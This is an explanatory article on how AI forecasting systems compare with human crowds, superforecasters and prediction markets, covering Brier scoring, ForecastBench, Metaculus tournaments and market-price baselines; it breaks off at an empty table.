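# Where AI forecasts can beat crowds, and where that can be verified

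## What does it mean to beat a crowd at forecasting?

Judgemental forecasting means estimating the probabilities of future events by weighing news, past frequencies, expert opinion and other evidence, some of it hard to quantify. Statistical forecasting extrapolates from long runs of numbers, so people turn to judgement for events with few close precedents, such as an election or the first flight of a rocket. It was long a human activity, but in the past few years researchers and companies have also built AI forecasters. These are language models that estimate the probabilities of future events, usually with search tools and a fixed research procedure. The best of them are now about level with the best people. Whether they beat a crowd, meaning any pooled human estimate, depends on the crowd, the questions and the scoring method.

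### Questions and scores

A forecasting question comes with rules, written in advance, for deciding its answer, because without them two careful people can watch the same events and still disagree about who was right. Settling a question as yes or no by these rules is called resolving it. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reprints a question from April 2023: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" According to its background note, SpaceX had a launch licence but had just scrubbed an attempt because of a frozen valve. The question would resolve Yes only if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on April 30. Forecasting opened on April 17, Starship lifted off on April 20, and the question resolved Yes ten days before its deadline.

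Once a question resolves, anyone can score the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − x)² over all the questions, where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and one who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

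The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the true chance of an event is q. With probability q it happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise the score is p². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give the short proof that the expected score comes to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term depends only on the event, so no forecaster can remove it. The first is zero only when p equals q, so people who want the best expected score should report what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The plain distance between p and x is not proper. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p, so someone who thinks an event is 70% likely would get the best expected score by reporting 100%.

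A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if the reward follows the score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the World Cup prediction tournaments of the mathematics department at York. It warns against a winner-takes-all prize, because players in second or third place near the end would start to exaggerate their forecasts in the hope of a lucky jump. MacKay, who was leading the first tournament with a few games to go, instead made more cautious forecasts, and then noticed that they nearly matched the bookmakers' odds, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along.

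### Which crowd

The most visible crowds today are prediction markets. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) defines them as exchanges that specialise in event contracts, which pay out depending on whether a specified event occurs. The two dominant exchanges are Kalshi and Polymarket. A contract costs between 1 and 99 cents and pays $1 if it turns out right, so its price doubles as a probability (AIBM, 2026). A trader who believes the chance is 80% expects to make 20 cents on a 60-cent contract, and buying it pushes the price up. News also moves the price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a market on whether the AI model Grok 4 would come out before the end of 2025. On June 27 Elon Musk announced a release just after July 4, and the price jumped to between 95 and 99 cents.

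Economists have argued over how closely prediction market prices reflect traders' average belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* shows that when risk-neutral traders disagree, the price only narrows their average belief to an interval centred on that price. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* shows that, for a broad class of models, the price is usually close to the average belief. The dispute matters little for comparing accuracy, because a price published before the event can be given a Brier score like any other forecast.

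In a forecasting tournament, participants submit probabilities directly instead of trading, and the organiser scores them and combines them into a crowd estimate. The forecasting website Metaculus publishes its combined estimate as the Community Prediction. In its seasonal Metaculus Cup, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares to a World Cup of forecasting, people and AI systems forecast the same fifty or so questions.

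Pools of this kind are hard to beat, partly because of arithmetic. Say two people forecast an event at 40% and 80%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, but their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. This holds for any number of people, so the more a group disagrees, the more the score of its average forecast improves on the average of its members' scores. Weaker forecasters can also improve a pool. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the pool of all forecasters consistently did better than a pool of only the best five, ten or thirty.

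Superforecasters are people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research popularized the term, and Metaculus pays a comparable group, its Pro forecasters. Summarizing earlier research, Alur and colleagues write that superforecasters are rare and consistently outperform even the pooled crowd, but that their skill in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another. Subject-matter experts, by contrast, are often poor forecasters in their own field.

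Some crowds are harder to beat than others. Alur and colleagues report scores for three of them on 76 questions that ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting questions, took from prediction markets. The general public's median answer scored 0.104, the market price 0.097 and the superforecasters' median answer 0.074, where lower is better. Across the benchmark's full set of 498 questions, each question received about 49 answers from the public and about eight from superforecasters.

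### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models that follow a research routine. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues observe in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) that the top systems still rely primarily on off-the-shelf models, with forecasting-specific software, called scaffolding, built around them. Xu, Tang and colleagues describe the general form in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) as a loop. The system starts with the question and the information available before a cut-off time. It then chooses an action such as a web search, takes in the result and updates its working notes, and it repeats these steps until it submits a probability.

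Searching only on the question's own words tends to miss relevant information, so Halawi and colleagues had their model split each question into sub-questions and search on those too. For an election, the direct query was about polls, while the sub-questions covered campaign finances, economic indicators and geopolitical events. Newer systems also let the model choose each query based on the last result. The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, works this way. Its accuracy depends heavily on search. On 64 live market questions from August 2025, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, a score worse than answering 50% every time.

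*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) traces one run of a model forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would display "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025, after President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. The model began at 50%. Its first search suggested that attempts at renaming usually fail, and it dropped to 5%. It then found the executive order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label, and it rose to 65%. Several more searches didn't change its estimate. It was already concerned that the map's web address looked like that of an old static page, and that the site relied on static map images that somebody has to edit by hand. It put these two concerns together only when it submitted its forecast. It reasoned that such sites take one to three years to update and lowered its estimate to 28%, and the question resolved No.

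Four other runs of the same system on the same question missed the point about static maps, and the five forecasts averaged 57%. That averaged forecast scored 0.32, while the run that got it right scored 0.08. But the five runs' individual scores averaged roughly 0.36, so pooling the forecasts still did better than picking a run at random would on average, and nobody knows beforehand which run will be the good one. Averaging helps human crowds for the same reason, and this explains much of how these systems are designed. On ForecastBench, a single run of the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1182, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140.

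That system then takes two more steps. First, a supervisor, another instance of a language model, reads the ten lines of reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs searches to settle them. It overrides the average only when it has high confidence in the change. The second step is a statistical correction, needed because language models hedge and may give 60% where 85% would be right. The correction multiplies the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the square root of 3, which turns 80% into about 92% and leaves 50% unchanged. The complete system scored 0.1076. These refinements may not help other systems. Murphy tried the same kind of supervisor in preliminary tests and got worse results than from a plain average, and found no clear overall gain from recalibrating the main model's forecasts.

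Another option is to pool forecasts from different models. Aitchison and colleagues found that many leading models make highly correlated predictions, so extra forecasts from the same or similar models add little. The best pools combined accurate models whose errors differed. The user doesn't see these steps. For $8, a commercial system from FutureSearch answered a question from Astral Codex Ten in five minutes with a probability, a page of reasoning and 212 sources.

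### The edge

A Brier score alone is a poor measure of skill because it depends so much on the questions. In Murphy's tests, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. A better measure compares two forecasters on the same questions at the same time. A forecaster's edge is the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's own, so a positive edge means the forecaster did better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this measure the Alpha Score. They use the market price at the submission deadline as the crowd's forecast, so an AI forecaster that copies that price has an edge of exactly zero.

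Take their example, in which the market price is 60% and the AI forecaster gives 80%.

| | Market's score | AI forecaster's score | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.16 | 0.04 | +0.12 |
| The event does not happen | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |

If the true chance is 80%, the expected edge is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = +0.04, which is the square of the market's 20-point error. Yet the AI forecaster still loses one time in five, by more than twice the margin of a win, so a single result is very poor evidence of who had the better probability.

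If the crowd's forecast is b, the forecaster's is p and the true chance is q, the forecaster's expected edge is (b − q)² − (p − q)². The forecaster therefore only needs to be closer to the true chance than the crowd is to come out ahead on average. In the example, 80% is the better forecast if the true chance is above 70%, and 60% is better if it is below.

Over many questions, a forecaster can beat a crowd through better calibration or better discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to events that won't. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. Trading profit is a different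 measure because it also depends on the timing and size of bets.

It also matters whether the AI forecaster was given the crowd's forecast first. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it. The score with the price helps show whether the AI can improve on a price it already has, while the score without it is the better guide to how the AI would do where no price exists.

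### Thin information and slow answers

Because (p − q)² is never negative, the expected edge cannot exceed (b − q)², the square of the crowd's error. If the crowd is 2 points off, even a forecaster who knows the true chance can expect to gain only 0.0004. If it is 20 points off, the maximum expected gain is 0.04, a hundred times larger. The possible gain therefore depends on how much information is already behind the crowd's estimate. A deep information environment has many informed people, a lot of money or extensive public analysis behind the estimate, so large errors should be rare. A thin one has little of any of these, or no estimate at all.

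Money is an imperfect sign of a crowd's depth. The magazine Asterisk (2026) compared thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket markets and found that higher trading volume went with higher accuracy only among those that ran for 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. A small crowd can also gain depth by drawing on a large one, as MacKay's head of department did with the bookmakers.

Depth varies independently of feedback, which is how often and how soon answers arrive, though people often confuse the two. Depth determines whether an AI forecaster can win, and feedback determines whether anyone can show that it did. Feedback matters because one result is mostly luck, and telling a small edge from chance can take hundreds of resolved questions.

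Prediction markets on US interest rates are heavily traded and give quick feedback. The Federal Reserve sets rates about every six weeks, and Asterisk found that these markets made up 85% of the $1.25 billion traded in markets that help readers interpret the news. Futures traders and professional economists forecast the same decisions. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in a Federal Reserve working paper, judge Kalshi's economic markets a valuable, continuously updated benchmark. The frequent decisions would soon show how an AI forecaster compares with the market price, but it has little room to improve on that price.

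Kalshi's early markets on weekly COVID-19 case numbers gave equally quick feedback but drew only about $8,000 each. One, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 for the week ending December 28, 2021, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes. The price scored 0.94. A forecaster who had given the event only a 30% chance would have had an edge of 0.45 on that question. One miss doesn't show that a market is inaccurate, but a weekly series provides about fifty questions a year for testing it.

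The betting market on a US presidential election is deep, but feedback is slow. Bettors put $400 million on Donald Trump's inauguration after the 2024 vote, and pollsters, journalists and campaigns study every contest for months. But the election happens only once every four years, so a forecaster who was 5 points closer to the truth than the market each time would need several lifetimes to prove it from presidential elections alone.

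Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States will halve by 2040. No busy market covers this question. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7%, a rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. If all three are badly wrong, nobody will know for many years, and perhaps not even then. The United States does not routinely count colds, so a real halving might be hard to demonstrate, which was one of the reasons FutureSearch's system gave for its low number.

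## How do AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters?

In 2024 the best human forecasters were clearly ahead. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-4 and similar models, without search or special prompting, were much less accurate than human crowds. Schoenegger and colleagues found that a pool of 12 language models rivalled human forecasts in one tournament, but Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that the tournament had too few questions to prove much. Since then the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus have each run a series of comparisons on events that had not yet happened. In both series, the gap almost closed between 2025 and the summer of 2026.

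### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, built ForecastBench to compare AI forecasters with superforecasters and the general public. Nobody knows the answers to its questions when forecasts are submitted, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. The benchmark has two kinds of question.

Software writes dataset questions from templates, using public data series on conflicts, economies, share prices and similar subjects. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will be at least 10% higher than this month. Forecasters make eight forecasts for each question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

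Market questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The organisers choose questions with a lot of active trading, so the crowd is usually fairly large. In the original design, a forecast on an unresolved market question gets a provisional score equal to its squared distance from the platform's crowd estimate from the day before. A forecaster who rightly disagrees with the crowd therefore loses points until the question resolves.

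AI teams receive new questions every two weeks and have 24 hours to answer them, a limit meant to stop people from answering by hand. The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, on 200 questions. Their median forecast beat the best model, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally accurate forecasters less than 0.1% of the time (p < 0.001). The leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only roughly matched the median answer of the general public.

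By July 2026 the Institute had not surveyed superforecasters again. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that the latest models and the 2024 panel answered none of the same questions. The benchmark compares them by adjusting each score for question difficulty.

As a simplified example, suppose the superforecasters scored 0.08 on the 2024 questions and a new AI system scores 0.08 on the 2026 questions, which may have been easier. An older model that answered both sets can be used to estimate the difference in difficulty. If it scored 0.12 on the 2024 questions and 0.10 on the 2026 questions, the later set was about 0.02 easier. Adding that difference to the new system's score gives 0.10, which is worse than the superforecasters' 0.08.

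This adjustment only works if the older model's ability stayed the same. In a review of research on AI forecasting, Metaculus (2026) cites evidence that models forecast worse as their training data age. If that happened to the older model here, the 2026 questions would look harder than they were, and the adjustment would overstate the new system's ability. ForecastBench's actual adjustment uses many forecasters at once, but it also has to make comparisons across a time gap that grows every month.

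On the adjusted scores, the superforecasters' lead shrank slowly at first. In October 2025 they scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, a gap of 0.020. By early 2026 the gap was 0.017, which Bastani and colleagues equated with about a year of AI progress. They extrapolated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

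Two systems shared second place at that point but worked differently. The AI company xAI ran a preview of its Grok 4.20 model eight times on each question, with search tools, and averaged the answers. The forecasting company Cassi built a longer pipeline that wrote sub-questions, filtered the search results, pooled forecasts from two models and had another model review the reasoning. On market questions, Cassi's system also compared its answer with the market price and reconsidered its answer if the two were far apart. That step improved its score by almost 0.01.

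### The parity finding of July 2026

Parity came a few months earlier than the central estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. Cassi's system was the closest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

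The result differs by type of question. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only those questions. Machines have an advantage there because people have to look up long runs of data and work out past frequencies by hand. Market questions more often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on these, the first identified AI system to do so, although an anonymous entry did too.

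The turnaround was fast, since superforecasters still led in the spring, with a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Cassi told the Institute that it had made only incremental improvements since January. Better underlying models may explain part of the change, and so may luck in which questions resolved.

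By September the superforecasters and the best AI system had almost identical overall scores. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) reports 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for the general public and a little over 61 for ordinary language models with no special tuning. The scores are on the benchmark's 100-point index, where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, so the 0.1-point gap between the top two is a difference of only about 0.0006 in Brier score. Harford also notes that these scores are far from perfect. A forecaster who gave every event a 68.9% chance would score 68.9 if all the events happened.

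The Institute warned that the comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time" and that rankings may shift as more questions resolve. It also judged the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

The top score also probably reflects some luck, because it is the best of many attempts. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 11, 2026, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*. But luck is a poor explanation for the whole result, because systems from three separate companies came close to the superforecasters at about the same time.

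As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out, the benchmark is also unfair to AI because it compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, which benefits from pooling. This matters less for the leading AI entries, which average several forecasts themselves.

### Bots against Pros

Scores in Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments need no adjustment for question difficulty, because people and AI forecasters ("bots") answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus staff write the questions by hand. In Spring 2026, for example, they asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. That season, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so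 the bots could not copy them.

The main comparison is between a team of bots and a team of Pros. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions cannot affect which bots are chosen. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bot team's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did.

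| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well. The Summer interval in the table is calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). It is wider than the Spring interval, so the Summer score is weaker evidence that the teams are level, even though it is closer to zero. Wilson found no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

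The bots showed no clear improvement relative to the Pros through the first four seasons, and they had their worst result in Q2 2025. By the next comparison, in early 2026, the gap had almost closed.

In Spring 2026, the Pros still outscored the bots on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which brought the averages close together. The bots led by 3.47 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 points on multiple-choice questions. Those comparisons included only 21 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may not last.

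Individual rankings look better for people. In Spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In Summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The Spring result is partly due to ranking by total points, which penalises forecasters for skipping questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, but would have come fifth by average score. Metaculus has a good reason to use totals, since a high average on a few questions may be luck. The margins between individuals were small compared with the uncertainty, and Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous.

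In the Summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best. Adding weaker forecasters can improve a human crowd, but many bots run on the same few models and probably make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel out.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest and Metaculus's most popular one for people. Bots can enter but cannot win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). In the Spring 2026 Cup, people finished first and second, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen finished third.

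A rank in the Cup can look strong or weak depending on which entrants are counted. Metaculus also entered a simple bot of its own, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search and little else. It came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But most entrants answer only some of the questions, and among the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of them, the bot was in the bottom half.

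During the summer Cup, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning it and a 95% chance of winning a Cup before 2030. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), bots held five of the top ten places on August 20, while the contest was still running. A bot called laertes was first with 661 points, and the best-placed person, benshindel, had 621. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks AI is now close to top human performance, but he compares such results to exhibition matches.

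The Economist reported on September 16 that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites that report as evidence that AI equals or beats top human performance in the Cup.

The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval because it has only about fifty questions, so luck can affect the rankings a lot. Earlier in the summer, only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, along with two of the bots, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th.

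### Good Judgment's objections

The strongest criticism of the parity finding has come from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but it also knows how superforecasters work. Its *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, objects that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI systems with forecasts people made in July 2024.

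The company also says that the superforecasters in that snapshot worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss a question and revise their estimates as news arrives. It points to randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's earlier research programme, in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

Good Judgment's other main complaint is about the questions. The Institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment considers these effectively dataset questions, because sports and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer them. It says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks for which there is little data. The company also asks whether the top systems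 forecast independently or mostly repeat market prices.

Superforecasters raised some of the same points before the July result. In a survey the Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* highlights their reasons. Several thought the benchmark's data-heavy questions and repeated attempts made an early AI win likely. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

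FutureEval largely answers the complaint about the frozen baseline. Its Pros made new forecasts in 2026 on the same questions as the bots, and the two teams still finished nearly level. So an out-of-date human panel cannot be the only reason AI looks as good as the best people. *Not So Fast* cites a Metaculus statement that its Pros led every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but that statement described the four seasons up to Q2 2025.

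FutureEval is a weaker answer to the complaint about working methods, because the tournament doesn't require forecasters to update and the Pro team's forecast is a median that Metaculus calculates afterwards. A group of superforecasters who debated each question and revised their answers for weeks might well beat both teams. Good Judgment says language models have not equalled its superforecasters in its client work, though it concedes the sample is small.

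In one public example, before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters kept their forecast of an interest rate cut at 100%, while the forecast from an AI system that the Financial Times tested fell below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates. But a 90% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.01, compared with 0 for the superforecasters (lower is better), so this case adds very little to the comparison.

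Metaculus notes that people, including its Pros, use language models in their own research. In an experiment with 991 participants, help from GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. Recent contests may therefore compare AI working alone with skilled people using AI. The July 2024 superforecasters had only the tools available then, which is another reason to want a new panel.

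The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote that it was gathering more human forecasts. Until the Institute scores that round, its parity finding depends on the 2024 panel. Good Judgment expects that the results of a single new round would also become outdated. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions chosen by real decision-makers.

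### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

Two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable when the results do not rule out equal accuracy. They may be about equally good, or the test may be too noisy to separate them. For example, in FutureEval's Q4 2024 season, the bots scored −8.9 and the confidence interval just included zero, so by the usual standard they were already indistinguishable from the Pros. They lost the next two seasons by 17.7 and 20 points.

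A narrow interval is much better evidence of near-equality than a high p-value. The Spring 2026 result is consistent with anything from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. A Pro lead of 4.87 would mean that the Pros gave the actual outcome about 5% more probability than the bots did on a typical question. The interval rules out a gap like the one in 2025, at least on questions of this kind, but it would take many more questions to tell which team is slightly better.

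ForecastBench's p-values should be read with the same care. If Google DeepMind's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, the superforecasters would still get a lead at least as big as the one they have about one time in seven, so the evidence that they are better is weak. Cassi's p-value of 0.41 is almost no evidence of a difference, but it is also consistent with a small real advantage for either side. These p-values account only for chance in how events turned out, not for possible errors in the difficulty adjustment or for whether the superforecasters would have done better as a team.

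People and AI can also earn equal average scores with different forecasts. In Spring 2026, the Pros won nearly two-thirds of the questions and the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the two teams must often have disagreed. Because averaging helps most when forecasts differ, someone who can afford both teams may gain more from averaging their forecasts than from knowing which team scores higher.

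## Can AI forecasters beat a busy prediction market?

A busy prediction market is harder to beat than a panel of experts who each answer once. Most AI forecasters that researchers have compared with market prices were less accurate than the prices. The best may have a small advantage, but the evidence is still weak. An AI forecaster that loses to the market can still be useful, because averaging its forecast with the price may be more accurate than the price alone.

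### Why the price is hard to improve on

Economists call a market efficient when its prices already reflect the available information. A forecaster gains no advantage in such a market by reading the same news as the traders, because the traders have already acted on it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) relies on this reasoning when it uses market prices in place of the unknown true probabilities of events.

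AI forecasters work mostly from public web pages, so to beat the market price they have to find something the traders missed or weigh the same evidence better. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites case studies in which prices did not fully reflect what insiders knew. An AI that searches the public web can't correct that kind of error, because it doesn't have the inside information either.

The type of crowd makes a big difference. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score of the market price, even after adjusting for the market's ability to keep updating. Schoenegger and colleagues' models had matched a human crowd of generalists who answered at the same time, without seeing each other's estimates and with no particular stake in being right. Traders choose the questions they know about, react to each other and lose money when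 they are wrong.

A busy market sometimes leaves forecasters almost no room to improve on its price. Before the Federal Reserve's January 2026 meeting, Kalshi traders put the chance of no change in interest rates at 99% (Fortune, 2026). A forecaster who correctly gave that outcome 100% would have beaten the market's Brier score by only 0.0001. Traders were much less sure how many cuts the whole year would bring, so a good forecaster had more room to improve on the market there.

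An AI that sees the market price before answering can match the market by repeating that price, so its score is hard to interpret without knowing what the price alone would have scored. On ForecastBench's original market questions, the best AI forecaster overall had the price in its prompt and scored 0.109, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). As Alur and colleagues point out, the AI would have done better by returning the price it was given.

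### The copier line

In August 2026 Dominus made this comparison across the whole of ForecastBench. The benchmark builds each question set ten days before forecasts are due and attaches the current market price to each market question. Once a question resolves, the benchmark compares each forecast with the market price from the day forecasts were due.

Dominus used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to calculate the average edge over the due-date price for each of the 527 entries with at least 50 such questions. To see how much luck could have affected each average, Dominus randomly resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times and recalculated the edge each time.

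Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Two came closest:

| | Average edge over the due-date price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | +0.0220 | +0.0055 to +0.0403 |
| Superforecasters' median | +0.0173 | +0.0016 to +0.0354 |

Each interval excludes zero when taken alone. Dominus argues that these two results can fairly be read without the correction because the Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment had already singled them out. That argument is weaker for Cassi's system than for the superforecasters, because the Institute chose Cassi's system for doing so well on the same leaderboard. But the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 resolved questions in a single round.

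The count of 442 is slightly unfair to the AI systems. On the 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the due-date price scored 0.0767 and the price from ten days earlier scored 0.0843. A system that simply copied the older price it was given would have an expected edge of about −0.008, so it could count as a loser.

Dominus therefore calculated what a pure copier would score on the benchmark's 100-point index, and called this the copier line. On August 11, copying the older price would have earned 70.9 points. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) were at or below the line. A system with web access might also look up the price on the due date, when it submits its forecast. Copying that price would have earned 72.3 points, and 88% of entries were at or below that score.

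ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the older price in the prompt and once without. These models lack the tools and software that outside teams add. They scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. The typical gain in matched runs was about 16 points. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made their forecasts worse on average.

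*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) also found that models have little information about these questions without research. Six models forecast 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without search tools or market prices. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question a probability equal to the overall share that resolved Yes scored 0.216. Newer versions of Claude were no better than older ones. The study didn't compare the forecasts with market prices, and its newest models date from late 2025, so it can't show whether today's best systems beat a market.

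The copier line moves as more questions resolve, so index scores from different dates are hard to compare. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their edge over the market had not changed. The pool of resolved questions had become harder, and the index rescales everyone's score to match. Because of this rescaling, the best AI score's rise from 75.8 to 76.6 over the same months represents a much larger improvement than it appears to.

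### Resemblance is not proof of copying

Good Judgment questioned whether the top AI systems forecast independently. It pointed to GPT-4.5, whose forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Dominus found 77 entries with correlations above 0.95. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard put 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price.

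Copying would produce numbers like these, but so could independent forecasting. About half of the benchmark's market questions had prices within 5 points of 0 or 100%. If traders put an event at 1%, a sensible forecaster who has never seen the price will probably also give a very low number, so having many such questions raises the correlation.

Forecasts can also move towards the market price because the forecaster has found the same evidence as the traders. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the AIA Forecaster on 1,750 questions from open markets while blocking its access to prices. Search reduced the average squared difference between its forecasts and the market's from 0.091 to 0.052.

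A better test is to run the same system with and without the market price, or to give it a false price and see whether its forecast moves toward it. ForecastBench has run the first test on its own models, but outside teams do not publish what information their systems get. The superforecasters also had the price, and some used it openly. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Starting from the price is reasonable if the forecaster then adds something to it.

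An edge is a poor measure of what a forecaster adds to the market price. It subtracts the same market score from the score of everyone who answers the same questions, so it ranks them exactly as the Brier score does, and a forecaster that copies the price perfectly can rank above one with useful information of its own. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) instead fitted a statistical model that predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added an AI's forecast and checked how much more probability the model gave to what happened.

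Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, AI forecasts produced a gain of about 0.1%, which showed no sign of growing as models improved. Individual superforecasters produced a gain of about 9%, although that figure comes from 23 people in one round. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems itself, based its main result on the benchmark's standard runs of general-purpose models. Outside systems that did more research seemed to add slightly more.

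### How a worse forecaster can improve the price

Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster on 322 markets in politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. They asked for a forecast at five dates in the life of each market, for a total of 1,610 questions. This was a backtest: the events had already happened, and the system was supposed to use only earlier information. Some of the markets may not have been very busy. The researchers called them liquid but required only 5,000 contracts traded, and a contract costs less than a dollar.

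| | Brier score on the 1,610 questions |
|---|---|
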